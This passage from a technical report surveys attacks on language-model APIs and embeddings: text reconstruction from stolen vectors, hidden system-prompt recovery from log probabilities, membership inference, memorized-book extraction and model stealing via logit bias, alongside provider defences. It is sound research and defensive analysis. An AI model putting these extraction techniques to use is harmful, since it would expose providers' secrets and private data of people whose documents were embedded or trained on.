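To prepare the attack on the OpenAI model, Elaasar and Lopes trained the first-guess model for 13 hours and the correction model for about 48 hours, using five professional graphics processors. Once trained, the models work on any vector from that encoder.

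Some newer methods skip this training. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviews six inversion methods, including one of these, ZSInvert, in which a language model proposes texts and the encoder's similarity scores guide it towards the target. Only one of the six works without any access to the encoder, and it needs a small set of leaked texts with their vectors. Its reconstructions of news articles embedded by an OpenAI model were poor, scoring 0.13 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording on which an exact match scores 1.

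### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

An attacker who steals a database of embeddings may not know which encoder produced them. Keeping the encoder's name secret provides limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that a search system's results can reveal which encoder it uses, because two encoders often rank documents differently for odd queries such as random letters or "Short answer only". If the documents are public, an outsider can run the same queries through several known encoders and rule out those whose results differ from the system's. This works only if the right encoder is among the candidates, and it does not reveal the stored vectors.

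*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, in which the attacker has a large set of stolen vectors but no access to the encoder that produced them and no matching texts. The attacker does have a different encoder and knows the language of the documents.

The method relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Suppose a hospital's encoder places texts about flu close to texts about fever and far from texts about invoices. Another encoder will assign different vectors to these texts, but the pattern of distances between them will probably be much the same. If the patterns are similar, the method may be able to line up the two sets of vectors without knowing which ones represent the same text.

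Jha and colleagues trained a network, vec2vec, to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's through a shared space. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, which pushes vec2vec to produce realistic translations. Translating a vector there and back must also return roughly the original, and pairs of vectors must stay about as similar to each other as before. In one test, the full method matched 91% of texts correctly, and leaving out any one of these parts reduced that to zero.

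The researchers counted a match when, out of 8,192 candidates, the vector closest to a text's translated vector was the one the second encoder gave the same text. On text from the same source as the training data, vec2vec's match rate was 82% to 100% across pairs of five open encoders. The rate was much lower on medical records, ranging from 1% to 60% when the two encoders were built on different base models.

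The researchers also tried to recover information from the translated vectors. For each medical record, they picked the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the encoders had different base models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for genuine vectors from a known encoder. The translation therefore preserved some medical information but lost most of it.

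They then ran a text-recovery method on translated vectors from 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing some information about the original email. The reconstruction of one email about an expense report mentioned an "upcoming expense statement". Other reconstructions revealed names of people and companies. Morris and colleagues recovered text exactly, which these reconstructions did not, but revealing even the subject of a confidential email can be damaging.

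The method needs a lot of vectors. In one test, it matched 92% of texts with 1 million vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000. A small company's database might therefore be safe from this attack for now, while a leaked database with millions of documents in ordinary English would be a better target. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to run it several times and keep the best result.

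### Noise, secret transformations and encryption

Adding a little random noise to each stored vector can stop the basic version of Vec2Text. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered search quality by about 2% but cut a measure of how many phrases the attack recovered to 13% of its original value.

A short calculation helps explain why noise affects search less than text recovery. In a vector of 768 numbers with length 1, noise of 0.01 on each number adds an error of length about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28. The noisy vector still has a similarity of about 0.96 to the original, which is usually close enough to find related documents. But in the Nabo Gass example, the correct text had a similarity of 1.00 and a wrong guess had 0.99, a difference small enough for noise to hide.

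This result is probably close to the best case for the defender, because the attacker had trained only on clean vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) also reports that conventional methods mostly fail against noise, but introduces one designed to recover text from noisy vectors. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of how noise affects search, arguing that search stays useful only if the noise is very small.

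Noise may work better in systems that don't need a single searchable vector. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) combined each group of four tokens into one vector, then added noise. An inversion method that needs no training failed to recover meaningful wording from these vectors. An attacker who trained an inversion model on such vectors might do better.

Another defense is to transform the vectors with a secret key. Multiplying them all by a secret number doesn't protect them, since an attacker can rescale each vector to length 1. A secret rotation is stronger. It changes every number but preserves the distances between vectors, so search works as before. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 vectors. Vec2Text scored 0.073 on ROUGE-L against the rotated vectors and 0.215 after the researchers reversed the rotation, about the same as the 0.207 it scored without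 protection. The server has to store the key to use it, so someone who breaks into the server may take both the key and the vectors.

An attacker without the key might still get around a rotation. *SHARD* (2026) points out that ALGEN, an inversion method from 2025, can align an unknown set of vectors with a known one using a few matching pairs. This weakens any defence that relies only on hiding the vectors' orientation. *SHARD* also describes defences that alter vectors to make the recovered text less predictable, though they make search rankings somewhat less accurate.

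*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that the major vector database vendors encrypt only the disk and the connection. The database still holds readable vectors in memory and returns them through its API. A thief who steals a disk gets nothing useful, but a stolen password or a dishonest employee at the vendor could still expose the vectors. Researchers have proposed ways to search vectors while they stay encrypted, but no vendor the paper reviewed had deployed one.

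Deleting a document may not prevent its text from being recovered. Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave the numbers in storage. *Ghost Vectors* shows that these numbers can still be used to reconstruct text. It proposes encrypting the vectors and destroying the key to delete them.

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting vectors as carefully as the text they came from, and Elaasar and Lopes say that vectors should have the same access rules and retention periods as their source text. Customers should therefore hold a vendor that receives only vectors to the same security requirements as one that receives the documents.

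## Hidden prompts and training data in log probabilities

Someone who receives a model's log probabilities may be able to work out a prompt they were never shown, or judge whether the model trained on a particular passage. Log probabilities are meant only to predict the next token, but they also carry information about everything that came before it. Recovering a prompt from them is more surprising than recovering text from an embedding, which is meant to represent that text.

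### Why probabilities reveal earlier text

Suppose a furniture shop and an astronomy course each put hidden instructions in front of the words "The cat sat on the", and the toy model gives these probabilities:

| Hidden instructions | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Astronomy course | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

If the model always picks its most likely token, it writes "mat" in both cases, so the text reveals nothing about the instructions, but the differences in the other two probabilities do. A real model computes tens of thousands of probabilities from a hidden state that depends on all the preceding text, so many more such differences are possible.

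Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long a word continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities as more text follows it. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after the swap. The KL divergence can fall to zero when the changed word is far back, because it depends mainly on the most likely tokens. A bit-by-bit comparison still showed differences, and much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose.

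Many products put a system prompt, a set of instructions that users can't see, before each message. The prompt may contain a company's trade secrets or private data, and an application may also add other people's documents. All of this text affects the log probabilities.

The attacker still has to receive those numbers, though. A developer who calls an API can receive them, but usually wrote the system prompt. The product's users usually see only text, and an API doesn't send one customer's log probabilities to another. The danger is greatest when an application passes the numbers to its users, or when an outsider handles part of the computation. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes the second case, in which several parties share the work of running a model and the last one sees the output for somebody else's prompt.

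### Recovering a prompt from one set of probabilities

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, to turn probabilities back into prompts. They cut the target model's 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces, converted each piece into a vector, and fed the vectors to T5, a small open language model, as if they were the words of a sentence. They trained the inverter on 2.33 million prompts. The targets were two versions of Meta's open 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a base version that continues text and a chat version trained to follow instructions.

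| Method | Exact prompts, chat version | Exact prompts, base version |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter using probabilities | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Inverter using the answer's text | 0% | Not reported |
| Best written request to reveal the prompt | 0% | 36.5% |

Simply asking for the prompt worked better on the base version, which tends to repeat its input. It failed on the chat version, which had instructions to keep the prompt secret. The text-based inverter never recovered a whole prompt, but it often came close. Its token F1, a score out of 100 for how well the recovered tokens match the real ones, was 65.1, compared with 75.8 for the probability-based inverter.

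Names were difficult to recover even with probabilities. In one case, the inverter recovered the structure of a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but replaced the book with J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The attack also needs nearly the whole list of probabilities. When Morris and colleagues kept only the K highest probabilities, recovery was poor until K approached the size of the vocabulary, so the 20 values that some APIs return would not be enough. An attacker would have to find the rest, for example through logit bias. The researchers showed that this can work, but they tested it on a simulated API running their own copy of Llama 2.

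### Combining several steps of an answer

The 2023 method used only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Each additional token would have added tens of thousands of numbers to process. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) represented each token's probabilities with fewer numbers, which is possible because a model's outputs lie in a low-dimensional space.

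Their method, PILS, takes the log probabilities of slightly more than d tokens, where d is the hidden dimension, and subtracts the log probability of a reference token R from each:

log pᵢ − log p_R = (wᵢ − w_R)·h

Here wᵢ is token i's row of the projection layer. In the four-token example, the hidden state (1, 2) gave log probabilities of −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. With the third token as the reference, the first two differences are −2 and −1, which are the hidden state's numbers negated and in reverse order. With a real model, the attacker doesn't know the rows, so the differences give the hidden state in unknown coordinates. An inverter can learn to read those coordinates as long as they stay the same.

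A poor choice of tokens can lose information. With the fourth token as the reference, the second difference is always twice the first, so it adds no information. Nazir and colleagues therefore chose tokens at random and used 100 more than the minimum. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that one step would take about 4,600 log probabilities instead of 100,277, so an attacker could collect 21 steps with fewer log probabilities than one step previously required.

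The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method is O2P, published in 2024. According to a later comparison, it uses about 64 answers to the same hidden prompt.

| Test prompts | Probabilities, one step | Text only | Probabilities, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Unfamiliar: programming tasks | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
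| Unfamiliar: chat requests, many of them toxic | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 17% to 60%, is therefore an improvement over a text-only method. The best earlier method that used probabilities recovered only 8.2% of the programming prompts.

The extra steps account for most of the gain, since PILS recovered 24.3% of the familiar prompts with only one step. Some parts of a prompt don't affect the output much until later in the answer. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only when the model was about to write "fear".

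Newer models may be harder to attack. Against Llama 3 Instruct, PILS recovered 32.6% of familiar prompts, 21.6% of programming prompts and 5.1% of the chat requests, although this version of PILS used 32 steps instead of 64. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training explains the drop.

System prompts were even harder to recover. On two collections of them, PILS had token F1 scores of 38.3 and 34.1, while the text-only method scored 25.3 and 32.2. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised PILS to 50.7 and 43.7. The text-only method reached 47.9 and 36.3 after similar training, but its target was GPT-3.5, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. At this level of overlap, an attacker would learn roughly what the prompt is about and some of its wording.

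PILS also works poorly on models it wasn't trained on. The inverter trained on Llama 2 had a token F1 of 37.7 on Mistral 7B, compared with 61.0 for the text-only method. An attacker would probably need to train a new inverter for each closed model. For a model as wide as Llama 2, training would require collecting about 4,200 log probabilities at each of 16 steps for 2 million prompts, or more than 130 billion values. Nazir and colleagues could collect them because they ran the model themselves, and no test of PILS used a closed model.

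Text-only methods have improved in the meantime. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict text backwards, from an answer to the prompt that came before it. The paper reports an exact-match score of 64.8% on Qwen3-0.6B from a single answer, compared with 25.4% for the best version of O2P. That may not be the share of prompts recovered perfectly, because the average token F1 was only 63.6%. Each perfect prompt should score 100% on that measure, so the average should be at least 64.8%. The exact-match score fell to 17% on Llama 2 Chat and was also much lower on GPT-4o, though the recovered prompts kept much of the original meaning.

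An attacker may not need an inverter to recover a system prompt. Suhail and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple text attacks revealed the system prompts of deployed models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is a capture-the-flag study, in which an attacker tries to obtain a secret, and its title states its main finding. Log probabilities are most useful against a model that refuses to repeat its instructions, but for most products it is easier to extract the prompt through conversation.

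### Judging whether a text was in the training data

Deciding whether a model trained on a given text is called membership inference. It relies on the tendency of models to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The basic score is the average log probability of the text's tokens:

LL(x) = (1/L) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A sentence can also score well because it is ordinary, so better methods try to correct for this. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, since a passage outside the training data usually contains at least a few words to which the model assigns low probability. ReCaLL puts unrelated text from outside the training data in front of the passage and measures how far the passage's score falls. The score tends to fall further for passages from the training data.

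These methods need a log probability for every token of a text the outsider chooses, and many APIs don't provide that. An outsider could submit the beginning of the text and look for the next word among the 20 most likely, but the surprising words that matter most may not be listed. According to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), top-K access is still not enough for current attacks of this kind.

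Text-only methods estimate the missing probabilities by sampling. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) give the model the start of a passage, ask repeatedly for the next word, and count how often the right word or a similar one appears. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine such counts into an estimate of the average log probability. Both teams tested four open models on short Wikipedia passages.

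| Method | Access needed | Correct ranking | Training passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | Log probabilities | 65.0% | 14.2% |
| Min-K% | Log probabilities | 67.2% | 19.0% |
| ReCaLL | Log probabilities | 85.2% | 32.7% |
| Yi and Li, exact words | Text | 77.5% | 22.8% |
| Niu and colleagues | Text | 84.8% | 35.2% |

"Correct ranking" is the chance that a method scores a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows results when each method is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the passages from outside the training data.

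On average, the best text-only method did about as well as ReCaLL, though it also used a few passages already known to be in the training data. ReCaLL was clearly better on LLaMA-13B, at 89.1% to 75.9%. The main advantage of log probabilities may be that they require fewer requests. With 32 words, 10 samples per word and three contexts, Niu and colleagues' method takes nearly 1,000 requests to test one passage, while a service that scored submitted text could provide the same information in three.

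Niu and colleagues also tested closed models. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, they identified an average of 42.0% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The test was probably easier than a real dispute over training data. The training passages described events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and the others described events from 2025, so a model could predict the 2025 passages less well simply because the events were new.

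Even if accurate, these rates are weak evidence about any single document. If 100 of 10,000 candidate passages were in the training data, the method would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 495. Whether a text counts as training data can also be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and that a lightly edited training text may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the original.

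### Estimating how likely a model is to reproduce a text

For privacy and copyright, whether a model will reproduce a passage often matters more than whether it was trained on it. Log probabilities let someone calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage without generating outputs until it appears. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will write the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so only about 0.5% of the time, so a handful of test runs would probably not produce the passage.

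*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this kind of calculation to 200 books and 14 open models. Memorization varied greatly between books and models, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorized most of several books and all of a few.

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that membership inference is a poor guide to the risk of extraction. Training might raise a passage's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which is strong evidence of membership, but the model would still be very unlikely to reproduce the passage. A famous quotation's probability might rise from 40% to 50%, which is weak evidence of membership, even though anyone can extract the quotation. They prove that a limit on one risk doesn't guarantee a limit on the other.

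An API meets a separate proposed standard, (l, b)-inextractability, if an attacker would need at least 2ᵇ attempts on average to make the model output any protected sequence of l tokens. This minimum average is one attempt at b = 0, about 1,000 at b = 10, and about 4.3 billion at b = 32.

To estimate b, Liu and colleagues use the rank of each correct token. Some APIs let users restrict the model to its k likeliest tokens and raise the temperature, which evens out their probabilities. If the correct token ranks third, an attacker could remove everything below it and make the remaining three almost equally likely, which gives a chance of up to 1/3. The estimate multiplies these chances:

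p ≤ Πₜ (1/rₜ), b = −log₂ p

Here rₜ is the correct token's rank at position t. The value of b for the whole protected collection comes from its most easily extracted sequence. For a four-token sequence with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 3, p is 1/6, so the attacker would need about six attempts.

When an API gives access to only the top m tokens, the estimate uses the model's ordinary probability for any token ranked below m. If m were 2 in this example and the last token had an ordinary probability of 9%, the expected number of attempts would rise from 6 to 22. Liu and colleagues list m as 20 for GPT-4 and Gemini and 5 for Microsoft's Azure service, and they list GPT-5 and Claude as providing no probabilities.

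Their tests used only open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with simulated API limits. With m = 20 and sequences of 10 tokens, they compared how many attempts it took to extract web text from Llama with how many it took to guess the text using another language model. For many sequences, b fell from around 10 to nearly 0, or from about 1,000 attempts to about one.

On a collection of books, an attacker could extract 20% of the sequences from the original Llama model at b = 32. Instruction training, followed by training against verbatim copying, reduced this to 0.4%. Adding limits on API access reduced it further, to 0.03%.

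These are worst-case figures for an attacker who knows the rank of every correct token and adjusts the settings at each position, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge a real attacker couldn't do. The measure also combines seeing the top probabilities with controlling how the model samples from them, so the fall from 0.4% to 0.03% doesn't show the effect of hiding log probabilities alone. A low b doesn't prove that a text was in the training data either, because the researchers found that some sequences from outside it also had a low b.

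Text-only access is enough to extract a memorized passage when the correct token ranks first at every position, because always choosing the top token then reproduces the whole passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books that four production models had memorized. For closed models, this is more direct evidence of extraction than the estimates based on log probabilities.

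## Restricting or altering what the API returns

Most attacks that use log probabilities depend on an API option that the provider can remove, limit or distort. Carlini and colleagues listed several such defences and warned that each would also make the API less useful to customers. A defence that stops one attack can barely affect another. For example, recovering the projection layer requires accurate scores for tens of thousands of tokens, while someone training a copy of the model can learn a good deal from noisy scores.

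### Restricting logit bias

Removing logit bias is the simplest option. Every attack that Carlini and colleagues developed uses it to reveal hidden tokens, and without it an attacker would also struggle to collect the long lists of probabilities that prompt inversion requires. Removing it does not prevent distillation from text or the rough estimate of model width that Ellis and colleagues made from the chosen tokens' log probabilities.

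Customers who lose access to logit bias lose the ability to ban words, along with other uses. Researchers have used it to keep a model's output within set limits and to shift the model's choices in ways that imitate fine-tuning without changing any weights.

A provider could instead offer a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores. Carlini and colleagues expect this to preserve some of the uses and still prevent their attack. But the ban would probably have to leave the returned log probabilities unchanged. In the toy model, removing "moon" before the softmax would raise the probability of "mat" from 66.5% to 73.1%, and a customer could calculate from that rise that "moon" had a probability of 9%. The attack with a bias of −1 relied on the same leak.

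A provider can also keep both logit bias and log probabilities but forbid customers to use them in the same request. Extraction is about ten times cheaper with both, so this rule makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's 2024 fix had much the same effect.

OpenAI had already stopped letting customers combine the echo setting with log probabilities in 2023. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the answer, so using the two together gave a log probability for every token of the prompt. Most tests of whether a text was in the training data need those values, so the change probably made such tests harder.

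### Fewer scores and fewer queries

Lowering K, the number of log probabilities returned per token, slows the extraction of hidden scores. With the reference-token method, extracting the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 5,300 queries per prompt at K = 20, 25,000 at K = 5 and 100,000 at K = 2. An attacker with enough money can still extract the scores at any of these values of K.

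Without logit bias, a low K is much more effective, because the attacker has no easy way to reach the other tokens. The loss to customers then depends on how they use the log probabilities. Two of the uses Dong describes, accepting confident labels and checking answers against retrieved documents, would still work at K = 1 because they need only the chosen token's log probability. Dong's test for ambiguous cases compares the top two labels, so it needs K = 2, and autocomplete needs a longer list of suggestions.

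Rate limits are harder to design because they would have to keep an attacker from collecting as many scores per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions. Suppose an API returns five values per query and allows 800 queries with logit bias for each prompt. An attacker would get at most 4,000 scores per prompt, and so could not distinguish the widths of models with more than 4,000 hidden dimensions.

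Carlini and colleagues see several problems with this limit. The provider can't base it on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal the width. The provider would also have to record every query and count queries across all customers, since one attacker can open many accounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, note that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts. A shared count creates a privacy risk, because a customer who reached the limit early could infer that somebody else had sent the same prompt.

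Google has used a simpler limit, a daily maximum on requests with log probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on its developer forum, a user who got an error about this maximum after three calls described the feature as "unusable". A limit that low would stop any extraction attack, but it would also block nearly every product that relies on log probabilities.

### Disguising the hidden dimension

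A provider can also change the model so that its scores no longer reveal its width. The rank argument works only because the last step is a single matrix, so Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with two matrices separated by a nonlinear function. The first matrix would expand the hidden state into a vector longer than the vocabulary, and the second would produce the scores from the transformed vector.

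This approach requires too many weights to be practical for a large vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the second matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary projection layer for a model with a width of 4,096.

A cheaper method works on a model that has already been trained. The provider adds extra columns to the projection layer, at right angles to the real ones, and extends each hidden state with random numbers to match. The extra columns are small enough to have little effect on predictions but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

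Customers would hardly notice the change, but an attacker who expects it may be able to get around it. Because the random numbers differ each time, someone who repeats a prompt and averages the answers could shrink the false dimensions and leave the real ones. The defense also hides the width better than it hides the layer, since the real columns still contribute to every score.

Providers can't count on rounding a model's weights to hide its width either. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and got the same answer each time, with the same number of queries.

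### Noise that repeats with the prompt

Deliberate noise can be much larger than rounding errors. In Khilar's experiments, it spoiled the recovered matrix but left the estimate of the width correct, so hiding the width takes more noise or a better kind. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better kind. It assumes an attacker who wants the width, chooses prompts freely and sees the full list of logits for each one. The major APIs return less, so a defence that works in this setting should also work against a real customer.

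The obvious way to add noise is to draw a new random number for each logit on every request. An attacker can defeat this by sending the same prompt repeatedly, because averaging 100 responses cuts the noise to a tenth. In tests, this defense began to fail at about 40 repeats.

Their alternative adds the same noise each time a prompt is repeated, so repeating it reveals nothing new. The service passes the model's hidden state through a function with a secret key and uses the output to generate the noise. That output looks random to anyone without the key.

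The idea comes from watermarking, which slightly changes a model's word choices so that its owner can later recognize the text. A well-known watermark bases its changes on the last few tokens. Choosing the noise this way would be unsafe here, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens, receive the same noise each time and still find the model's width.

Boyle and colleagues also tried multiplying each prompt's logits by a random number. This badly damaged the model's output but left the width visible, because multiplying all the logits by the same number keeps them in the same low-dimensional space. In another test, they assigned noise in rank order, with the largest going to the highest logit. This kept the tokens in order, but the sorted noise revealed the width on its own.

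The version they recommend first applies a function called softplus to each logit z:

softplus(αz) = log(1 + exp(αz))

Softplus keeps the tokens' ranking and widens the gaps between the top ones, so the noise added afterwards is less likely to change which token ranks first. The scale factor α is a random number between 1 and 4 that varies by prompt.

They tested these methods on Mistral 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, using 10,000 prompts. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The fourth column gives the share of the 50 most likely tokens that stayed the same.

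| Change to the logits | MMLU accuracy | KL divergence from original | Top 50 unchanged | Width hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0 | 100% | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 0.12 | 85% | Yes |
| 2 added to half of tokens | 49.3% | 0.38 | 66% | Yes |
| Softplus only | 57.8% | 3.22 | 100% | No |
| Softplus, then 1 added to a quarter | 56.7% | 3.25 | 92% | No |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.27 | 94% | Yes |

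Softplus alone fails because an attacker can reverse it. Adding a fixed amount afterwards isn't enough either, because an attack designed for that case estimated the model's width at about 3,600. Softplus with random noise resisted every attack the researchers tried and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 percentage points.

The harm is much greater for anyone who uses the log probabilities themselves. A KL divergence of 3.27 means that the new probabilities differ greatly from the originals. With α = 2 and no noise, softplus would change the toy model's probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 84%, 13% and 3%. The order is the same, but the model looks far more certain than it is. Customers couldn't correct for this because α changes with every prompt, so a rule such as "accept any label above 90%" would become unreliable. Random noise without softplus reduces accuracy more but distorts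 the probabilities much less.

The softplus method therefore suits customers who read only the model's text, but a provider serving them could protect the scores more simply by not returning any. The method makes more sense for an API that returns only text but still offers logit bias, which an attacker can use to infer the scores. Boyle and colleagues tested it only on Mistral 7B and GPT-2, and they leave a fuller search for attacks to later work.

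### Noise for suspected copiers

*Caliber* addresses a different attacker, one who wants a working copy of the model and has no interest in its architecture. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary subscription, knows what task the model performs and trains a student model on the scores it returns. The provider, which already suspects the account, keeps it open but adds random noise to the scores it receives. Other customers continue to get accurate scores.

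The difficulty is choosing the amount of noise. The same noise does more damage to a model whose top two logits are usually close together. *Caliber* therefore measures noise relative to that gap:

v = σ² / S²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the median gap between the top two logits over a set of test questions. As v rises, accuracy falls along a similar curve for many models. A provider can decide, for example, that a suspected copier should get 75% of the model's normal accuracy, and use the curve to find how much noise to add. When each of eight language models had its own curve, accuracy differed from the target by an average of 1.4% of the target value.

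Wang and colleagues then tested whether the noise weakened copies. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. The attacker trained three smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, on the teacher's scores for the possible answers to 12,042 MMLU questions. The table gives accuracy on other MMLU questions. The last three columns show results when the noise reduced the teacher to 95%, 85% or 75% of its normal accuracy.

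| Model | Before copying | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Student, 0.5 billion | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Student, 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the 75% setting, the two larger students gained nothing from copying, and the smallest kept about a third of its gain. The 95% setting made little difference to the larger two. Wang and colleagues treat the small differences between neighbouring settings as a trend rather than firm results.

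The noise hurts an honest customer much more than it hurts a copier. At the 75% setting, the teacher's answers lost 19 percentage points of accuracy, while the students lost only 4 or 5. Many of the errors cancel out for a student, which learns from thousands of questions, but a customer has to rely on each individual answer. Whether *Caliber* is fair therefore depends on the system that decides which accounts to flag. Wang and colleagues recommend providing an appeals process, checking for bias against particular groups, and keeping *Caliber* out of safety-critical products.

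An attacker who suspects that the provider adds noise to the scores can send each query several times and average the results. In a test with image classifiers, this raised a student model's accuracy from 50.0% with one query per image to 60.4% with 16, almost the 60.5% it reached without the defence. When the provider used the same noise each time an image was sent, 16 queries gave only 50.3%. Boyle and colleagues chose the same remedy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could get new noise by slightly changing each input.

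The language models in these tests only chose from a short list of answers, and Wang and colleagues leave written answers to future work. The copiers that Anthropic and the US agencies described in 2026 collected written answers, so *Caliber* in its present form would probably not have affected them.

### What providers offer in December 2026

The largest providers have mostly chosen to stop returning log probabilities, especially from their newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support them or let customers set the temperature or top_p (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens). Carlini and colleagues had warned that these sampling controls might also leak scores, so removing them may prevent another leak, whether or not OpenAI intended that. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log probabilities.

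OpenAI added log probabilities to its main chat API in December 2023, but they became scarcer as the company moved to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off. They can't switch it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which implies that these three can still return log probabilities.

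Developers had found the same pattern in earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they reported that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned log probabilities with reasoning off, although for a time asking GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error. The thread also quotes an error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which is the closest OpenAI comes to explaining the restriction.

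Some older models remain available. OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o without a retirement notice, and a developer in *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)* describes reading log probabilities from GPT-4.1.

Google's policy has changed more often. In July 2025, Dong announced that Gemini could return log probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that Gemini 2.5 stopped returning them through the separate Gemini API that October, with no announcement that they had seen, although Vertex AI still returned them. Later, developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had stopped returning them on Vertex AI from one day to the next.

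In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing support was a bug or a decision. The reply said that the service was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason.

Another reply on the forum does explain a related omission, giving a product-design reason. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary had asked why a newer Google API had no setting for log probabilities. According to the reply, Google had simplified that API by removing alternative candidates, so that developers get the model's top output as "the single best answer".

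| Models | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently yes, with reasoning off |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | Yes, according to a user |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI | Users disagree |
| Anthropic: Claude | No, according to its 2025 guide |

Among other companies, the usual practice is the one that Ellis and colleagues found, a log probability for the chosen token only.

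Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions security in these notices and replies. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues state that both companies made the changes of early 2024 in response to the attack. Later removals may also have made extraction harder, but that doesn't show why the companies made them.

### What customers do without the numbers

A customer whose model no longer returns log probabilities can still estimate them by sampling, but this takes many more requests. In Dong's restaurant example, "Positive" would appear only about once in 125 requests, while a single request with log probabilities returned the values for all three labels.

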